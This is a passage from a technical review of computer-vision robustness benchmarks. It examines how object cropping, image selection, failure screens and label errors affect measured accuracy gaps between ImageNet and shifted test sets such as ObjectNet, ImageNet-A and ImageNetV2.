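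In *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, Borji followed his earlier suggestion and ran object detectors on ObjectNet, using 5,875 photographs from 29 categories that also occur in COCO. EfficientDet's average precision fell from 51.2 on COCO to 23.9 on ObjectNet, and DetectoRS's fell from 49.1 to 20.3. Both detectors were trained to locate objects in cluttered scenes, so they should be much better than an ImageNet classifier at finding the labelled object. Their lower precision on ObjectNet suggests that the dataset is also hard for other reasons.

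The size of those losses is less certain. Only one object in each ObjectNet photograph has a box, so if a detector correctly finds a chair behind the labelled banana, the chair may be counted as a false positive. COCO's score also covers 80 categories, compared with 29 here, and some of the category matches are loose, with coffee tables treated as COCO's "dining table" and briefcases as "suitcase".

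## Whether an object crop makes the comparison fairer

Cropping ObjectNet photographs to the labelled object raises accuracy, but a higher score doesn't make the test fairer by itself. Borji's case for the crop rests on four steps:

1. ObjectNet should test whether a classifier recognises one object.
2. In a cluttered photograph, the classifier can't know which object the label refers to.
3. A box round the labelled object settles this and gives the classifier no other help.
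4. Accuracy on the crops therefore measures recognition, and it is the right number to compare with accuracy on ImageNet.

### One object or a whole scene

In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) defend cropping on practical grounds. Many classifiers work inside larger systems that propose boxes around objects and pass the contents of each box to the classifier, so the classifier doesn't have to cope with a large or unusual background. Li and colleagues still think an ideal classifier would cope with one. For anyone who gives a classifier the whole photograph, background clutter is part of the change from ImageNet to ObjectNet, so the cropped score is too optimistic.

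Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found objects from several classes in a third of them. So the ImageNet reference score also depends partly on picking out the labelled object.

Their results partly support the second step. Clutter strongly affects which object the classifier EVA-02 names, but has little effect on whether it recognises something. In 91.1% of photographs with several classes, EVA-02 names an object that is present, but it names the largest one in only 58.8%. With six or more classes, it names an object that is present in 92.3% of photographs.

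The target isn't always ambiguous, though. The annotators also marked the objects that a person notices immediately. In 323 of the photographs with several classes, all of these dominant objects belonged to a single class, yet the ten models tested predicted that class only 63% to 82% of the time. A person could probably have guessed the intended object in those photographs, so the errors were at least partly the models' failure. The same may be true of many ObjectNet photographs, because workers lined up the object with a guide on their phone screen.

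The third step is the weakest. The person who draws the box knows the label, so the crop gives the classifier a location it didn't find itself. The crop also enlarges the object and removes its surroundings, which can help or hurt. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* gives an example of each, with CLIP choosing from a few names. CLIP classified an apple as a tennis ball in the whole photograph but correctly in the crop. It classified a car correctly in the whole photograph but as a plug in a tight crop.

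Cropping to an object can remove the only evidence of what it is. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of white cream on skin that would be impossible to tell apart from the cream alone. The cream in one is probably sunscreen, because the woman is on a beach in a bikini, and in the other it is probably body paint, because there seems to be a festival in the background.

### Cropping ImageNet's own photographs

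If a crop changes this much, the fourth step needs a reference set with the same treatment. Volkov and colleagues' new annotations, called ReImageNet, include boxes round the objects that stand out at first viewing. They cut out 96,051 tight crops, which cover a third of the photograph on average, and scored models in four ways:

- "Largest" uses one crop per photograph, from the biggest box.
- "Any" counts a photograph as correct if the model gets at least one of its crops right.
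- "All" treats every crop as a separate image.
- "ExCrops" expands each box in all four directions as far as possible without overlapping another box. It leaves out boxes that overlapped from the start. The resulting 38,628 crops each contain exactly one annotated object and cover 82% of the photograph on average.

The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the eight models. Gemma 4 is a chat model, SigLIP2-g works like CLIP, and the other two are conventional classifiers.

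| Model | Whole photograph | Largest | Any | All | ExCrops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 75.41 | 69.76 | 81.69 | 59.68 | 65.78 |
| SigLIP2-g | 89.00 | 82.21 | 92.96 | 71.41 | 78.87 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 90.53 | 79.49 | 90.74 | 59.12 | 77.28 |
| EVA-02 | 91.43 | 80.64 | 92.16 | 57.95 | 77.81 |

The eight models are 5.6 to 11.0 points less accurate on a crop of the largest object than on the whole photograph. At face value, this means comparing cropped ObjectNet with uncropped ImageNet exaggerates the remaining gap, because cropping would have lowered ImageNet accuracy too.

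Most of that drop seems to come from the scoring, however. Volkov and colleagues use multi-label scoring on whole photographs, whereas on the largest crop only the name of that object counts. They report enough detail to apply the stricter rule to the whole photographs too. EVA-02 is right on 91.5% of the 31,448 photographs with one class, and it names the largest object in 58.8% of the 16,666 with several:

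```
(31,448 × 91.5% + 16,666 × 58.8%) / 48,114 ≈ 80.2%
```

This is almost the same as its 80.6% on the crops. By the same calculation, cropping makes no difference for EfficientNet-L2 and adds about 4 points for Gemma 4 and SigLIP2-g. So when the target is the same, a tight crop of the largest object does little harm on average and helps some models. Subtracting up to 11 points from Borji's remaining gap would be a mistake.

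The larger losses under "All" occur instead because many of these crops show small things that are hard to recognise without their surroundings, such as a sock in a photograph labelled "fountain". Volkov and colleagues suggest that conventional classifiers lose the most, up to 33.5 points, because they were trained on full images rather than small, tight crops.

ExCrops keep more of the surroundings but still score 9.6 to 13.6 points below whole photographs. If a photograph has only one box, nothing limits the expansion, so the crop is the whole photograph. The loss therefore probably comes from photographs with several boxes, where a crop may show a minor object that the model could ignore in the full picture. ExCrops score higher than "All", which Volkov and colleagues attribute to the extra context, but leaving out overlapping boxes may also have raised their score by removing some of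 the hardest objects.

The ImageNet equivalent of Borji's crops would be a crop of the object that the original label names, which is often not the largest one in the image. None of the four settings closely matches that crop.

### Automatic boxes on both datasets

*Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* comes closer, because it crops both ImageNet and the shifted sets in the same way. A detector called OWLv2 proposes boxes and gives each one an objectness score w, which is high if the box seems to frame a complete object of any kind. The classifier then names the content of each box with a confidence p, and the method keeps the answer from the box with the highest product:

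```
chosen box = argmax over boxes k of w_k × p_k
```

Suppose the detector gives a toaster an objectness of 0.5 and a banana 0.4, and the classifier gives the toaster a confidence of 60% and the banana 90%. Multiplying objectness by confidence gives 0.30 for the toaster and 0.36 for the banana, so the system answers "banana". The method never uses the correct label, so the system has to find the object itself.

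The paper also tests boxes that depend on the label. The detector selects the region most similar to example images of the correct class. As with Borji's boxes, the label determines where the box goes, but here a detector places it.

The table shows accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points. ConvNeXt V2-Tiny is a conventional classifier about the same size as a ResNet-50, and SigLIP2 works like CLIP. All the models choose among 1,000 classes on every dataset. The reference isn't class-matched, so the changes between rows are more informative than the absolute gaps.

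| Model and frame | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A gap | ObjectNet gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, whole photograph | 82.35 | 10.36 | 25.70 | 72.0 | 56.7 |
| ConvNeXt, centre crop | 82.89 | 13.77 | 37.53 | 69.1 | 45.4 |
| ConvNeXt, automatic box | 82.23 | 29.99 | 39.25 | 52.2 | 43.0 |
| ConvNeXt, box from the label | 83.68 | 36.24 | 44.83 | 47.4 | 38.9 |
| EVA-02, whole photograph | 90.05 | 67.07 | 57.49 | 23.0 | 32.6 |
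| EVA-02, automatic box | 88.56 | 67.32 | 61.87 | 21.2 | 26.7 |
| EVA-02, box from the label | 89.51 | 71.85 | 68.97 | 17.7 | 20.5 |
| SigLIP2, whole photograph | 82.12 | 60.93 | 60.68 | 21.2 | 21.4 |
| SigLIP2, automatic box | 77.15 | 64.63 | 59.44 | 12.5 | 17.7 |

On ObjectNet, a plain centre crop raises ConvNeXt's accuracy by 11.8 points, nearly as much as the automatic box, which raises it by 13.6. The paper's whole-photograph baseline leaves out the usual centre crop, which makes the box look more useful than it is. Starting from the centre crop, the automatic box narrows the ObjectNet gap by only 2.4 points, and the box from the label narrows it by 6.5 points, or 14%. That 14% is close to the 12% to 18% for the large BiT networks with Borji's hand-drawn boxes.

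Finding the object matters much more on ImageNet-A, where the centre crop adds only 3.4 points for ConvNeXt and the automatic box adds 19.6.

Comparing the two kinds of box also gives a rough estimate of how much it helps to locate the object using its label. On ObjectNet, the label-based box adds 5.6 points over the automatic box for ConvNeXt and 7.1 for EVA-02. Part of this gain comes from resolving the ambiguity, as Borji intended, and part from finding the object so that the classifier doesn't have to.

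When ObjectNet is cropped, cropping ImageNet too changes the gap little for the two conventional classifiers. With boxes from the label, ConvNeXt's ObjectNet gap is 38.9 points if both sets are cropped and 37.5 if only ObjectNet is. For EVA-02, the gaps are 20.5 and 21.1 points.

The results differ for SigLIP2, whose accuracy falls by 1.2 points on ObjectNet and 5.0 on ImageNet with the automatic boxes. Cropping only ObjectNet would therefore widen the gap to 22.7 points, while cropping both sets narrows it to 17.7 because accuracy falls more on ImageNet. If the evaluator instead takes the box with the highest objectness, SigLIP2's ObjectNet accuracy rises to 63.7% and the gap falls to 11.3 points, but most of that reduction comes from a 7.1-point loss on ImageNet.

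Cropping both sets the same way is fair, but it doesn't guarantee a meaningful gap. An evaluator should also report the two accuracies and check that cropping hasn't lowered accuracy on the reference set. SigLIP2 apparently needs some of the surroundings. When the method keeps the stronger of the answers from the best crop and the whole photograph, SigLIP2 reaches 82.4% on ImageNet and 64.0% on ObjectNet, both higher than with whole photographs alone. The paper acknowledges that combining two predictions may account for part of the gain.

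None of these studies compares hand-drawn crops of the labelled object in ObjectNet with equivalent crops of the matching ImageNet classes. Much of the data needed for this comparison already exists, since Borji's bounding boxes cover the 113 ObjectNet labels and ReImageNet's cover the ImageNet validation images.

### Less background or a larger object

Li and colleagues tested how cropping to the labelled object affects accuracy on ImageNet-A. Ten volunteers removed a few images that were unrecognisable or showed several classes, then drew boxes round the labelled objects in the rest. On the resulting 7,373 crops, accuracy rose from 0% to 25.2% for a ResNet-50 and from 38.1% to 49.3% for EfficientNet-B7, a stronger classifier.

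Li and colleagues then repeated the ResNet-50 test while keeping the objects close to their original size. For example, if an object measured 107 by 73 pixels in the resized photograph, the network received the crop at 112 by 112 pixels instead of 224 by 224. Accuracy was 16.9%, so they attribute the first 16.9 points mainly to removing the background and the other 8.2 mainly to enlarging the object.

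This split is only approximate. The network accepted only certain input sizes, so an object 60 pixels wide was still enlarged to 112 pixels. Small inputs also differ from what the network saw in training, which may have lowered the 16.9% figure. ResNet-50 starts at zero because of ImageNet-A's failure screen, so almost any change to the picture would have raised its score.

Size matters for the smallest objects. Doubling the width and height of 868 crops that the network first received at 28 by 28 pixels raised accuracy from 7.6% to 27.5%. The background was the same in both tests.

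Size and background also interact. *Corner Cases*, a 2025 paper, uses artificial images that vary the background, the object's size and its position. Most of the models it tests rely heavily on misleading backgrounds when the object is small and far from the centre. A crop changes all three conditions at once, so its effect can't be attributed to clutter alone.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a detector could locate the objects in ImageNet-A. The detector proposed boxes, EfficientNet-B7 classified the 20 most promising ones, and its most confident prediction became the answer. Accuracy reached 45.7%, which was about two-thirds of the gain from the hand-drawn boxes. The photograph therefore already contained much of the information that the hand-drawn box supplied, but the classifier didn't use it when given the whole picture.

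### Zooming in on the centre

An evaluator can get part of the benefit of an object crop without locating the object. In *ImageNet-Hard* (2023), Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues enlarged each ImageNet-A photograph and kept only the centre, which raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%.

Taesiri and colleagues also divided each photograph into a three-by-three grid and tried several zoom levels at each position. For each position, they counted how often a ResNet-50 was right at one or more zoom levels. Accuracy was highest at the centre on every dataset. The worst position was about 25 points lower on ImageNet-A and about 23 on ObjectNet, compared with 1 to 5 on the other datasets. They attribute the ObjectNet result to the long, narrow format of phone photographs.

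Because of this centre bias, a new classifier could score higher on both datasets by giving more weight to the middle of the picture, without getting any better at recognising odd shapes or unusual angles. The bias also helps explain why ConvNeXt gained so much from a plain centre crop on ObjectNet.

Zooming in on the centre helped all the classifiers trained on ImageNet, but not CLIP. Taesiri and colleagues found that CLIP needs some background and performs poorly on tightly cropped objects. A single cropping rule can therefore favour one type of model, even if the evaluator applies it to both datasets.

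### The best of 324 crops

Taesiri and colleagues also measured how well a classifier could do with ideal framing. They resized each photograph to 36 scales and took nine crops at each, for a total of 324 versions, some zoomed in and some zoomed out. They counted a photograph as correct if the classifier got at least one version right. The table compares this best-case accuracy with ordinary one-crop accuracy, in percent.

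| Model | ImageNet, one crop | ImageNet, best | ImageNet-A, one crop | ImageNet-A, best | ObjectNet, one crop | ObjectNet, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16 | 90.03 | 1.75 | 42.23 | 14.23 | 59.65 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75 | 96.78 | 0.21 | 66.68 | 36.18 | 76.83 |
| CLIP | 75.03 | 96.78 | 71.28 | 98.45 | 66.32 | 93.13 |

With the best of 324 crops, ResNet-50's ObjectNet gap falls from 39.6 points to 20.0, and CLIP's ImageNet-A gap falls from 3.8 points to minus 1.7. Taesiri and colleagues conclude that zooming has great potential, but that classifiers trained on ImageNet still fail on unusual objects even with the best framing.

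As a measure of recognition, the ceiling is much too generous. The evaluator needs the label to know which of the 324 answers to keep, and a classifier in use would have to choose one itself. So many attempts also leave a lot of room for luck. If a program guessed at random among K classes, its chance of being right at least once would be

```
1 − (1 − 1/K)^324
```

This is 28% for 1,000 classes and 80% for 200. Taesiri and colleagues give higher baselines, 32.4% and 100%, which assume the program never repeats a guess. A real classifier's answers are far from random and often repeat from crop to crop, so subtracting either baseline wouldn't correct the ceiling.

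Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, provides a better check by looking at photographs whose official label is wrong. Guo ran a ResNet-50 on the same grid of crops and used ReImageNet to separate right labels from wrong ones. Among the photographs that the network had missed at the centre, some crop produced the official label for 90% of the correctly labelled ones and 78% of the wrongly labelled ones.

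In 78% of the wrongly labelled misses, the network eventually gave the official label even though it was false. Guo suggests that this happens when a crop frames something similar to the labelled class. Wrong labels are often close to the correct one, so the network may be more likely to give them than a random class. Still, if it names absent objects this often, giving the correct label for at least one of 324 crops is weak evidence that it recognises the object.

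Guo's figures also suggest that false successes add about 5.5 percentage points to the ImageNet ceiling (0.25 × 0.28 × 0.78), roughly a quarter of the 21-point rise in the table. The ResNet-50 misclassifies about a quarter of the images at the centre, and 28% of those have a wrong label. The same counts don't exist for ObjectNet or ImageNet-A, so the effect on the gap is unknown.

The "Any" score on ReImageNet also allows the model multiple attempts, but only about two per photograph, and each crop frames a real object. The score is still an upper limit, because the model doesn't have to select which crop's prediction to use.

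### Matching ImageNet's framing

A looser crop can also reduce the background. To make the ImageNet-A-Plus dataset, Li and colleagues trimmed ImageNet-A photographs until the object filled about the same share of the picture as is usual for its class in ImageNet, which is 12% for a volleyball and 68% for a red fox. The object then has a normal size and keeps some of its surroundings, which answers two of the objections to a tight crop. For a comparison with ordinary ImageNet photographs, this is a better principle than tightly cropping only one of the two datasets.

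On the 3,286 photographs in ImageNet-A-Plus, cropping to the object raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy from 28.6% to 36.3%. It raised the accuracy of a version trained with AdvProp, a form of adversarial training, from 35.5% to 49.6%.

These gains probably understate the effect of the background, because Li and colleagues applied a second failure screen that removed every photograph a ResNet-50 recognised once its object was cropped. This discarded many of the cases in which the background had been the main problem. They also left out objects that took up less than an eighth of the usual share of the picture. A version without the second screen would give a much better estimate of how much framing contributes to the ImageNet-A gap.

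ImageNet-A-Plus is more useful for comparing classifiers with people. Li and colleagues trained four volunteers on the 200 classes and kept the two who scored at least 90% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On 600 of ImageNet-A-Plus's photographs, these two scored 79.5% and 76.7%. The best classifier scored 27 to 30 points lower, although the objects were as large in the frame as they usually are in ImageNet.

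## Which images and which labels count

Before any cropping, the makers of a test set choose which photographs to include and which label counts as correct for each. The choice of images alone can change accuracy by 14 points, as it does across the three published versions of ImageNetV2.

### Three versions of ImageNetV2

The ImageNetV2 scores quoted so far come from its MatchedFrequency version. Recht and colleagues also released two others, Threshold0.7 and TopImages. All three contain ten images per class from the same pool of Flickr candidates and differ only in the images' selection frequency.

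Selection frequency is the share of Mechanical Turk workers who pick an image when asked which pictures show a given class. If eight of ten workers pick a photograph for the class "goldfish", its selection frequency is 0.8. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures for one class, including a few from the original validation set, and at least ten workers saw each grid.

For MatchedFrequency, Recht and colleagues matched the original distribution of selection frequencies in each class. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures would come from that range. Threshold0.7 samples from pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and TopImages takes the ten pictures with the highest selection frequency in each class. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the original validation set, in percentage points.

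| Version | Top-1 change | Top-5 change | Average selection frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopImages | +2.1 | +1.8 | 0.93 |
| Threshold0.7 | −3.2 | −1.2 | 0.85 |
| MatchedFrequency | −11.8 | −8.2 | 0.73 |

Recht and colleagues checked all three versions by hand and removed wrongly labelled images, so an evaluator could defend any of them as a correct test set. But the choice of version affects accuracy about as much as the choice between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and networks tuned to match it.

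In the same measurements, the original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly below MatchedFrequency's 0.73. Classifiers still score nearly 12 points lower on MatchedFrequency, though they should do about equally well on both sets if selection frequency captures difficulty. Going by the table, a new set would need a selection frequency of about 0.9 to match the original accuracies. Either the new images are hard in some way that workers don't notice, or the original images are easier than their selection frequency would imply.

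### How noisy measurements made the new images harder

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues for the second explanation. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of what share of workers would pick an image, and matching two collections on that estimate introduces a bias if one collection was better to begin with.

Suppose every picture is either clear, so that 90% of workers would pick it, or doubtful, so that 60% would. Suppose also that 80% of ImageNet's pictures are clear but only 30% of the Flickr candidates are, because ImageNet's makers had already thrown out many doubtful ones. Now take a picture that exactly eight of ten workers picked. The chance of that result is 19.4% for a clear picture and 12.1% for a doubtful one, which gives

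```
ImageNet picture:   P(clear) = 0.8 × 0.194 / (0.8 × 0.194 + 0.2 × 0.121) ≈ 87%
Flickr candidate:   P(clear) = 0.3 × 0.194 / (0.3 × 0.194 + 0.7 × 0.121) ≈ 41%
```

Both pictures have a measured selection frequency of 0.8, so the matching procedure treats them as equal. But the Flickr picture is probably doubtful, while the ImageNet picture is probably clear. Over 10,000 pictures, this difference makes the new set harder even though the measured averages are the same.

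Engstrom and colleagues derive the size of the effect for a simple case in which the true selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1. With n workers per picture, the matched set has the distribution

```
n / (n + α + β) × ImageNet's distribution  +  (α + β) / (n + α + β) × Flickr's distribution
```

where α and β set the shape of the Flickr curve. If both are 2, ten workers produce a set that is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like the unfiltered candidates. The second part shrinks as the number of workers grows, but it never quite disappears.

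To test the explanation on real images, Engstrom and colleagues mixed pictures from both sets in the same grids and showed each picture to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. The new set was therefore 4.5 points lower, although it had appeared 2 points higher in the first study. Both figures are higher than they were there, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and admitted only workers with a good record. These changes shouldn't favour either set, because the workers couldn't tell which set a picture came from.

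The bias also appears in the original data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original workers per image instead of ten, the measurements became noisier and the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

They then estimated how accurate classifiers would be on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as ImageNet's. They did this in three ways, each of which removes more of the noise:

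| Correction | Remaining drop in points |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 |
| Reweighting by the new measurements | 5.7 |
| The same, with a jackknife correction | 4.6 |
| A statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 |

The jackknife leaves out one worker at a time and uses the resulting changes to estimate the bias that remains with 40 workers. The statistical model assumes one flexible shape for the distribution of true frequencies and another for how accuracy depends on them, then fits both to the data. Its estimate has a margin of error of ±1.5 points.

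On the last estimate, selection accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. That figure depends on the assumed shapes, although Engstrom and colleagues got similar results when they varied those shapes. The simplest correction needs much weaker assumptions and still removes half of the drop. The true remainder could also be smaller than 3.6 points, because none of the corrections accounts for some workers clicking more readily than others. ImageNet's images have also passed two rounds of judgment, one when the dataset was made and one years later, while the new images have passed only the later round.

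Recht and colleagues had also found that each point of accuracy gained on ImageNet came with a gain of about 1.1 points on ImageNetV2, so better classifiers had a smaller drop in accuracy between the two. After the correction, the gain is 1.01 ± 0.09 points, and it is no longer clear that the drop is smaller for better classifiers.

Most of the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 now seems to come from pictures that fewer workers recognise, and much less of it from new pictures of equal difficulty. The extra difficulty doesn't seem to affect trained people much. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment by Shankar and colleagues (2020, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*) in which people were about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. If that is right, the larger drop reflects a real weakness of the classifiers, even though it is a poor estimate of how much accuracy would fall if somebody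 merely collected ImageNet again.

### The bend in ImageNet-A's accuracies

Hendrycks and colleagues chose images for ImageNet-A that a classifier had misclassified, which affects the scores far more directly. According to Guo, a photograph qualified only if the ResNet-50s misclassified it in ten different crops. Hendrycks and colleagues also limited how many images could show the same pair of classes being confused.

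Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary images of the same classes. The plot bends sharply at the accuracy of a ResNet-50, whereas the plots for most shifted test sets are nearly straight lines. Classifiers less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, which is chance level for 200 classes. Among more accurate ones, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

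To see how a screen produces this bend, suppose a ResNet-50 classifies 600 of 1,000 candidate photographs correctly. A weaker classifier gets 500 right, including 490 of the ResNet-50's 600. A stronger one gets 750 right, including 550 of the 600. The screen removes the 600 photographs the ResNet-50 got right and keeps the other 400.

| Classifier | Accuracy before the screen | Accuracy after the screen |
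|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 50% | 2.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 60% | 0% |
| Stronger | 75% | 50% |

The stronger classifier's lead over the ResNet-50 has grown from 15 points to 50, although neither model has changed. The weaker classifier's accuracy falls to almost zero because it mostly recognises the same photographs as the ResNet-50.

A ResNet-50's gap of about 88 points on ImageNet-A therefore results partly from the screen, and it isn't comparable with its gap on ObjectNet or ImageNet-R, whose makers did not select images by ResNet-50's errors. The screen also exaggerates how quickly later classifiers improved. Taori and colleagues conclude that filtering against one model does not necessarily make a test harder for others. They cite a similar case from language research, a filtered test of everyday reasoning called Swag. The best model scored 59% when the test came out, and two months later a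 new model, BERT, scored 86%, slightly above a human expert.

### Accepting more than one label

Selection determines which photographs enter the average. The evaluator must also decide which answers to accept for each one. Volkov and colleagues define multi-label scoring on ImageNet as follows, in the notation used earlier:

```
multi-label accuracy = (1/|S'|) × Σ over x in S' of [ top class of F(x) within A belongs to L*(x) ]
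```

L*(x) contains every class that the annotators found in the picture and any class that means the same thing, such as "notebook computer" for "laptop". The rule also changes the set of images slightly, because S' leaves out pictures that show none of the 1,000 classes, for which no answer could be right.

Under this definition, the original label no longer counts if it is wrong. Some evaluators use a lenient rule that adds the newly found classes but keeps the original label. Guo compared the two rules on ImageNet-Hard, a test set of pictures that a CLIP model got wrong in all 324 crops of Taesiri and colleagues' grid. About half of its pictures come from ImageNet itself. On those, the lenient rule raised the best classifier's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. The strict rule, applied to the pictures that contain at least one ImageNet class, raised it only from 64.3% to 65.3%. Under the strict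 rule, the classifier gained credit for 26% of its former errors but lost credit for 13% of its former successes, because in those cases it had named things that weren't in the picture.

The result also depends on whose labels the evaluator uses. Several teams have relabelled some or all of ImageNet's validation images. Volkov and colleagues scored models with four of these earlier sets of labels and with their own, ReImageNet. The table gives accuracy in percent for EVA-02 and the chat model GPT-5.4 on three of the four earlier sets, leaving out the smallest, which covers only 5,440 images.

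| Earlier relabelling | Images | Model | Original labels | Earlier relabelling | ReImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReaL | 50,000 | GPT-5.4 | 71.3 | 77.5 | 77.6 |
| ReaL | 50,000 | EVA-02 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | EVA-02 | 90.7 | 96.3 | 91.2 |
| ImageNetMultiLabel | 10,000 | GPT-5.4 | 71.3 | 73.9 | 77.4 |
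| ImageNetMultiLabel | 10,000 | EVA-02 | 90.8 | 84.7 | 91.0 |

EVA-02 scores between 84.7% and 96.3%, depending on which of these three relabellings is used. The images differ somewhat between the rows, but that can't explain the spread, because EVA-02's accuracy with the original labels hardly varies. An evaluator who took the reference accuracy from one relabelling and the shifted accuracy from another could widen or narrow the gap by several points.

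### What ReImageNet found in ImageNet

Volkov and colleagues published ReImageNet in August 2026. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes. Before labelling a class, they studied its pictures and wrote down what it contained, since the official name often describes the pictures badly. Several models generated candidate classes and bounding boxes for the annotators.

Besides the 33.3% of images that show several ImageNet classes, the annotators found that about 12% of the 50,000 images have a wrong original label. According to the paper's image counts, 8.3% of all images show a different ImageNet class from the one in the label, and 3.8% show none.

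This is far more than the five errors in 1,500 that Russakovsky and colleagues found by hand, probably partly because the annotators looked more closely. For example, one picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a different desert snake that looks nearly the same. The annotators identified it by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. They were not species experts, so some of their corrections may also be wrong, and a second round of checking was still under way when the paper appeared.

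Guo measured the uncertainty by comparing ReImageNet with ReaL, for which Beyer and colleagues (2020) asked people to accept or reject classes that models suggested. The two agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images. About 6% of the original labels are wrong according to both, and about 20% according to at least one. The 12% is therefore a reasonable but imprecise middle figure.

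The new labels help some models much more than others. On the 48,114 images that show at least one ImageNet class, GPT-5.4 rises from 72.5% to 77.6%, and SigLIP2-g, a CLIP-like model, rises from 86.7% to 89.0%. EVA-02 barely changes, scoring 91.3% with one set of labels and 91.4% with the other. Volkov and colleagues attribute these differences to training, arguing that models that rely less on ImageNet's labels gain more when those labels are corrected.

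The reported accuracies and image counts imply that EVA-02 predicted the wrong original label for at least a third of the 4,150 images that have such a label but show another ImageNet class. Otherwise, its accuracy on the original labels would have been lower. Among images that show several classes and have a correct original label, it must have predicted that label at least 88% of the time. Yet it names the largest object in only 58.8% of images with several classes. EVA-02 has evidently learned which objects ImageNet tends to label, including some of the dataset's labeling mistakes.

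This habit raises the reference score but may not help on photographs that people collected and labelled differently. It should matter little on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, whose creators tried to remove pictures with several classes. On ObjectNet's cluttered photographs, a classifier with this habit could name an object that is in the picture and still be marked wrong more often than on ImageNet.

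### Estimating label errors from two models that agree

None of the studies described here provides a full relabelling, like ReImageNet, for ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R or ObjectNet. Volkov and colleagues therefore used the answers of two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, to estimate a minimum number of wrong labels in each dataset. They chose this pair because the two models tend to make different mistakes. If both classify a picture labelled "pier" as "suspension bridge", the label may well be wrong.

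The method has four steps:

1. Take the ImageNet images on which the two models give the same answer, limited to the classes of the shifted test set.
2. Use ReImageNet to find how often this shared answer is wrong. This gives the rate at which the models make the same mistake.
3. On the shifted test set, find how often the shared answer differs from the official label.
4. Subtract the first rate from the second and multiply by the number of shifted images on which the models agree.

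For ImageNet-A, the models agree on 3,541 of the 7,500 images. Their shared answer is wrong on 2.57% of the comparable ImageNet images and contradicts ImageNet-A's label on 14.80%, so

```
(14.80% − 2.57%) × 3,541 ≈ 433 wrong labels, or 5.8% of ImageNet-A
```

| Test set | Images on which the models agree | Shared answer wrong on ImageNet | Shared answer contradicts the label | Minimum number of wrong labels | Share of the set |
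|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 6,801 | 4.74% | 11.15% | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 3,541 | 2.57% | 14.80% | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 22,622 | 2.97% | 4.99% | 456 | 1.5% |
| ObjectNet | 11,916 | 5.30% | 8.96% | 436 | 2.3% |

These are minimums because the method can't detect wrong labels on images where the models disagree, which make up more than half of ImageNet-A. It also misses a wrong label when both models predict it.

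The figures are minimums only if, as the calculation assumes, the two models share mistakes as often on the shifted set as on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues state this assumption, but it is doubtful for ImageNet-A, where unusual backgrounds and small objects could cause both models to make the same mistakes. If they shared mistakes on 8% of its agreed images instead of 2.57%, the estimate would fall from 433 to about 240.

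A second problem affects ObjectNet and ImageNetV2 most. On ImageNet, the shared answer counts as right if it names anything in the ReImageNet list, but on the shifted sets it has to match the official label. If both models name the toaster in a photograph labelled "banana", the method counts a label error, although the label is only incomplete. For ObjectNet, a loose class mapping could add more of these false alarms.

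### Failure screens and wrong labels

A failure screen is especially likely to collect wrong labels, because a classifier that correctly names the object in a mislabelled picture is marked as failing. Guo measured the effect by applying 482 different screens to ImageNet's validation images and using ReImageNet to count the wrong labels among the survivors. The relation between the quantities is simple:

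```
share of wrong labels among survivors = π × c / f
```

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the whole collection, f is the share of all images that survive, and c is the share of the wrongly labelled images that survive. In Guo's data, π is 11.1%, slightly below ReImageNet's 12% because Guo leaves out images the annotators were unsure about.

Of the images that a single ResNet-50 misclassifies, 28% have a wrong label. The strictest filter, which keeps only images that all 66 conventional classifiers in the study misclassify, leaves just 3.8% of all images, and 61% of those have a wrong label. The image counts imply that this filter keeps about 21% of the wrongly labelled images but only 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones. Most of the correctly labelled images it keeps show several objects. Only 11% of the images it keeps are what a benchmark builder wants, correctly labelled pictures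 of a single object.

Across the screens, the share of wrong labels rises by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of remaining images halves. Guo fitted a curve to this pattern, and its predictions for screens built from other model families were off by 2.4 points on average.

ImageNet-A's screening rule doesn't fit the curve. Guo applied the rule to the 10,000 validation images from ImageNet-A's 200 classes, where 6.5% of the labels are wrong, and then repeated the test with all 1,000 classes as possible answers.

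| Allowed answers | Images that survive | Wrong labels among survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 classes | 2.3% | 24.1% |
| 1,000 classes | 6.9% | 28% |

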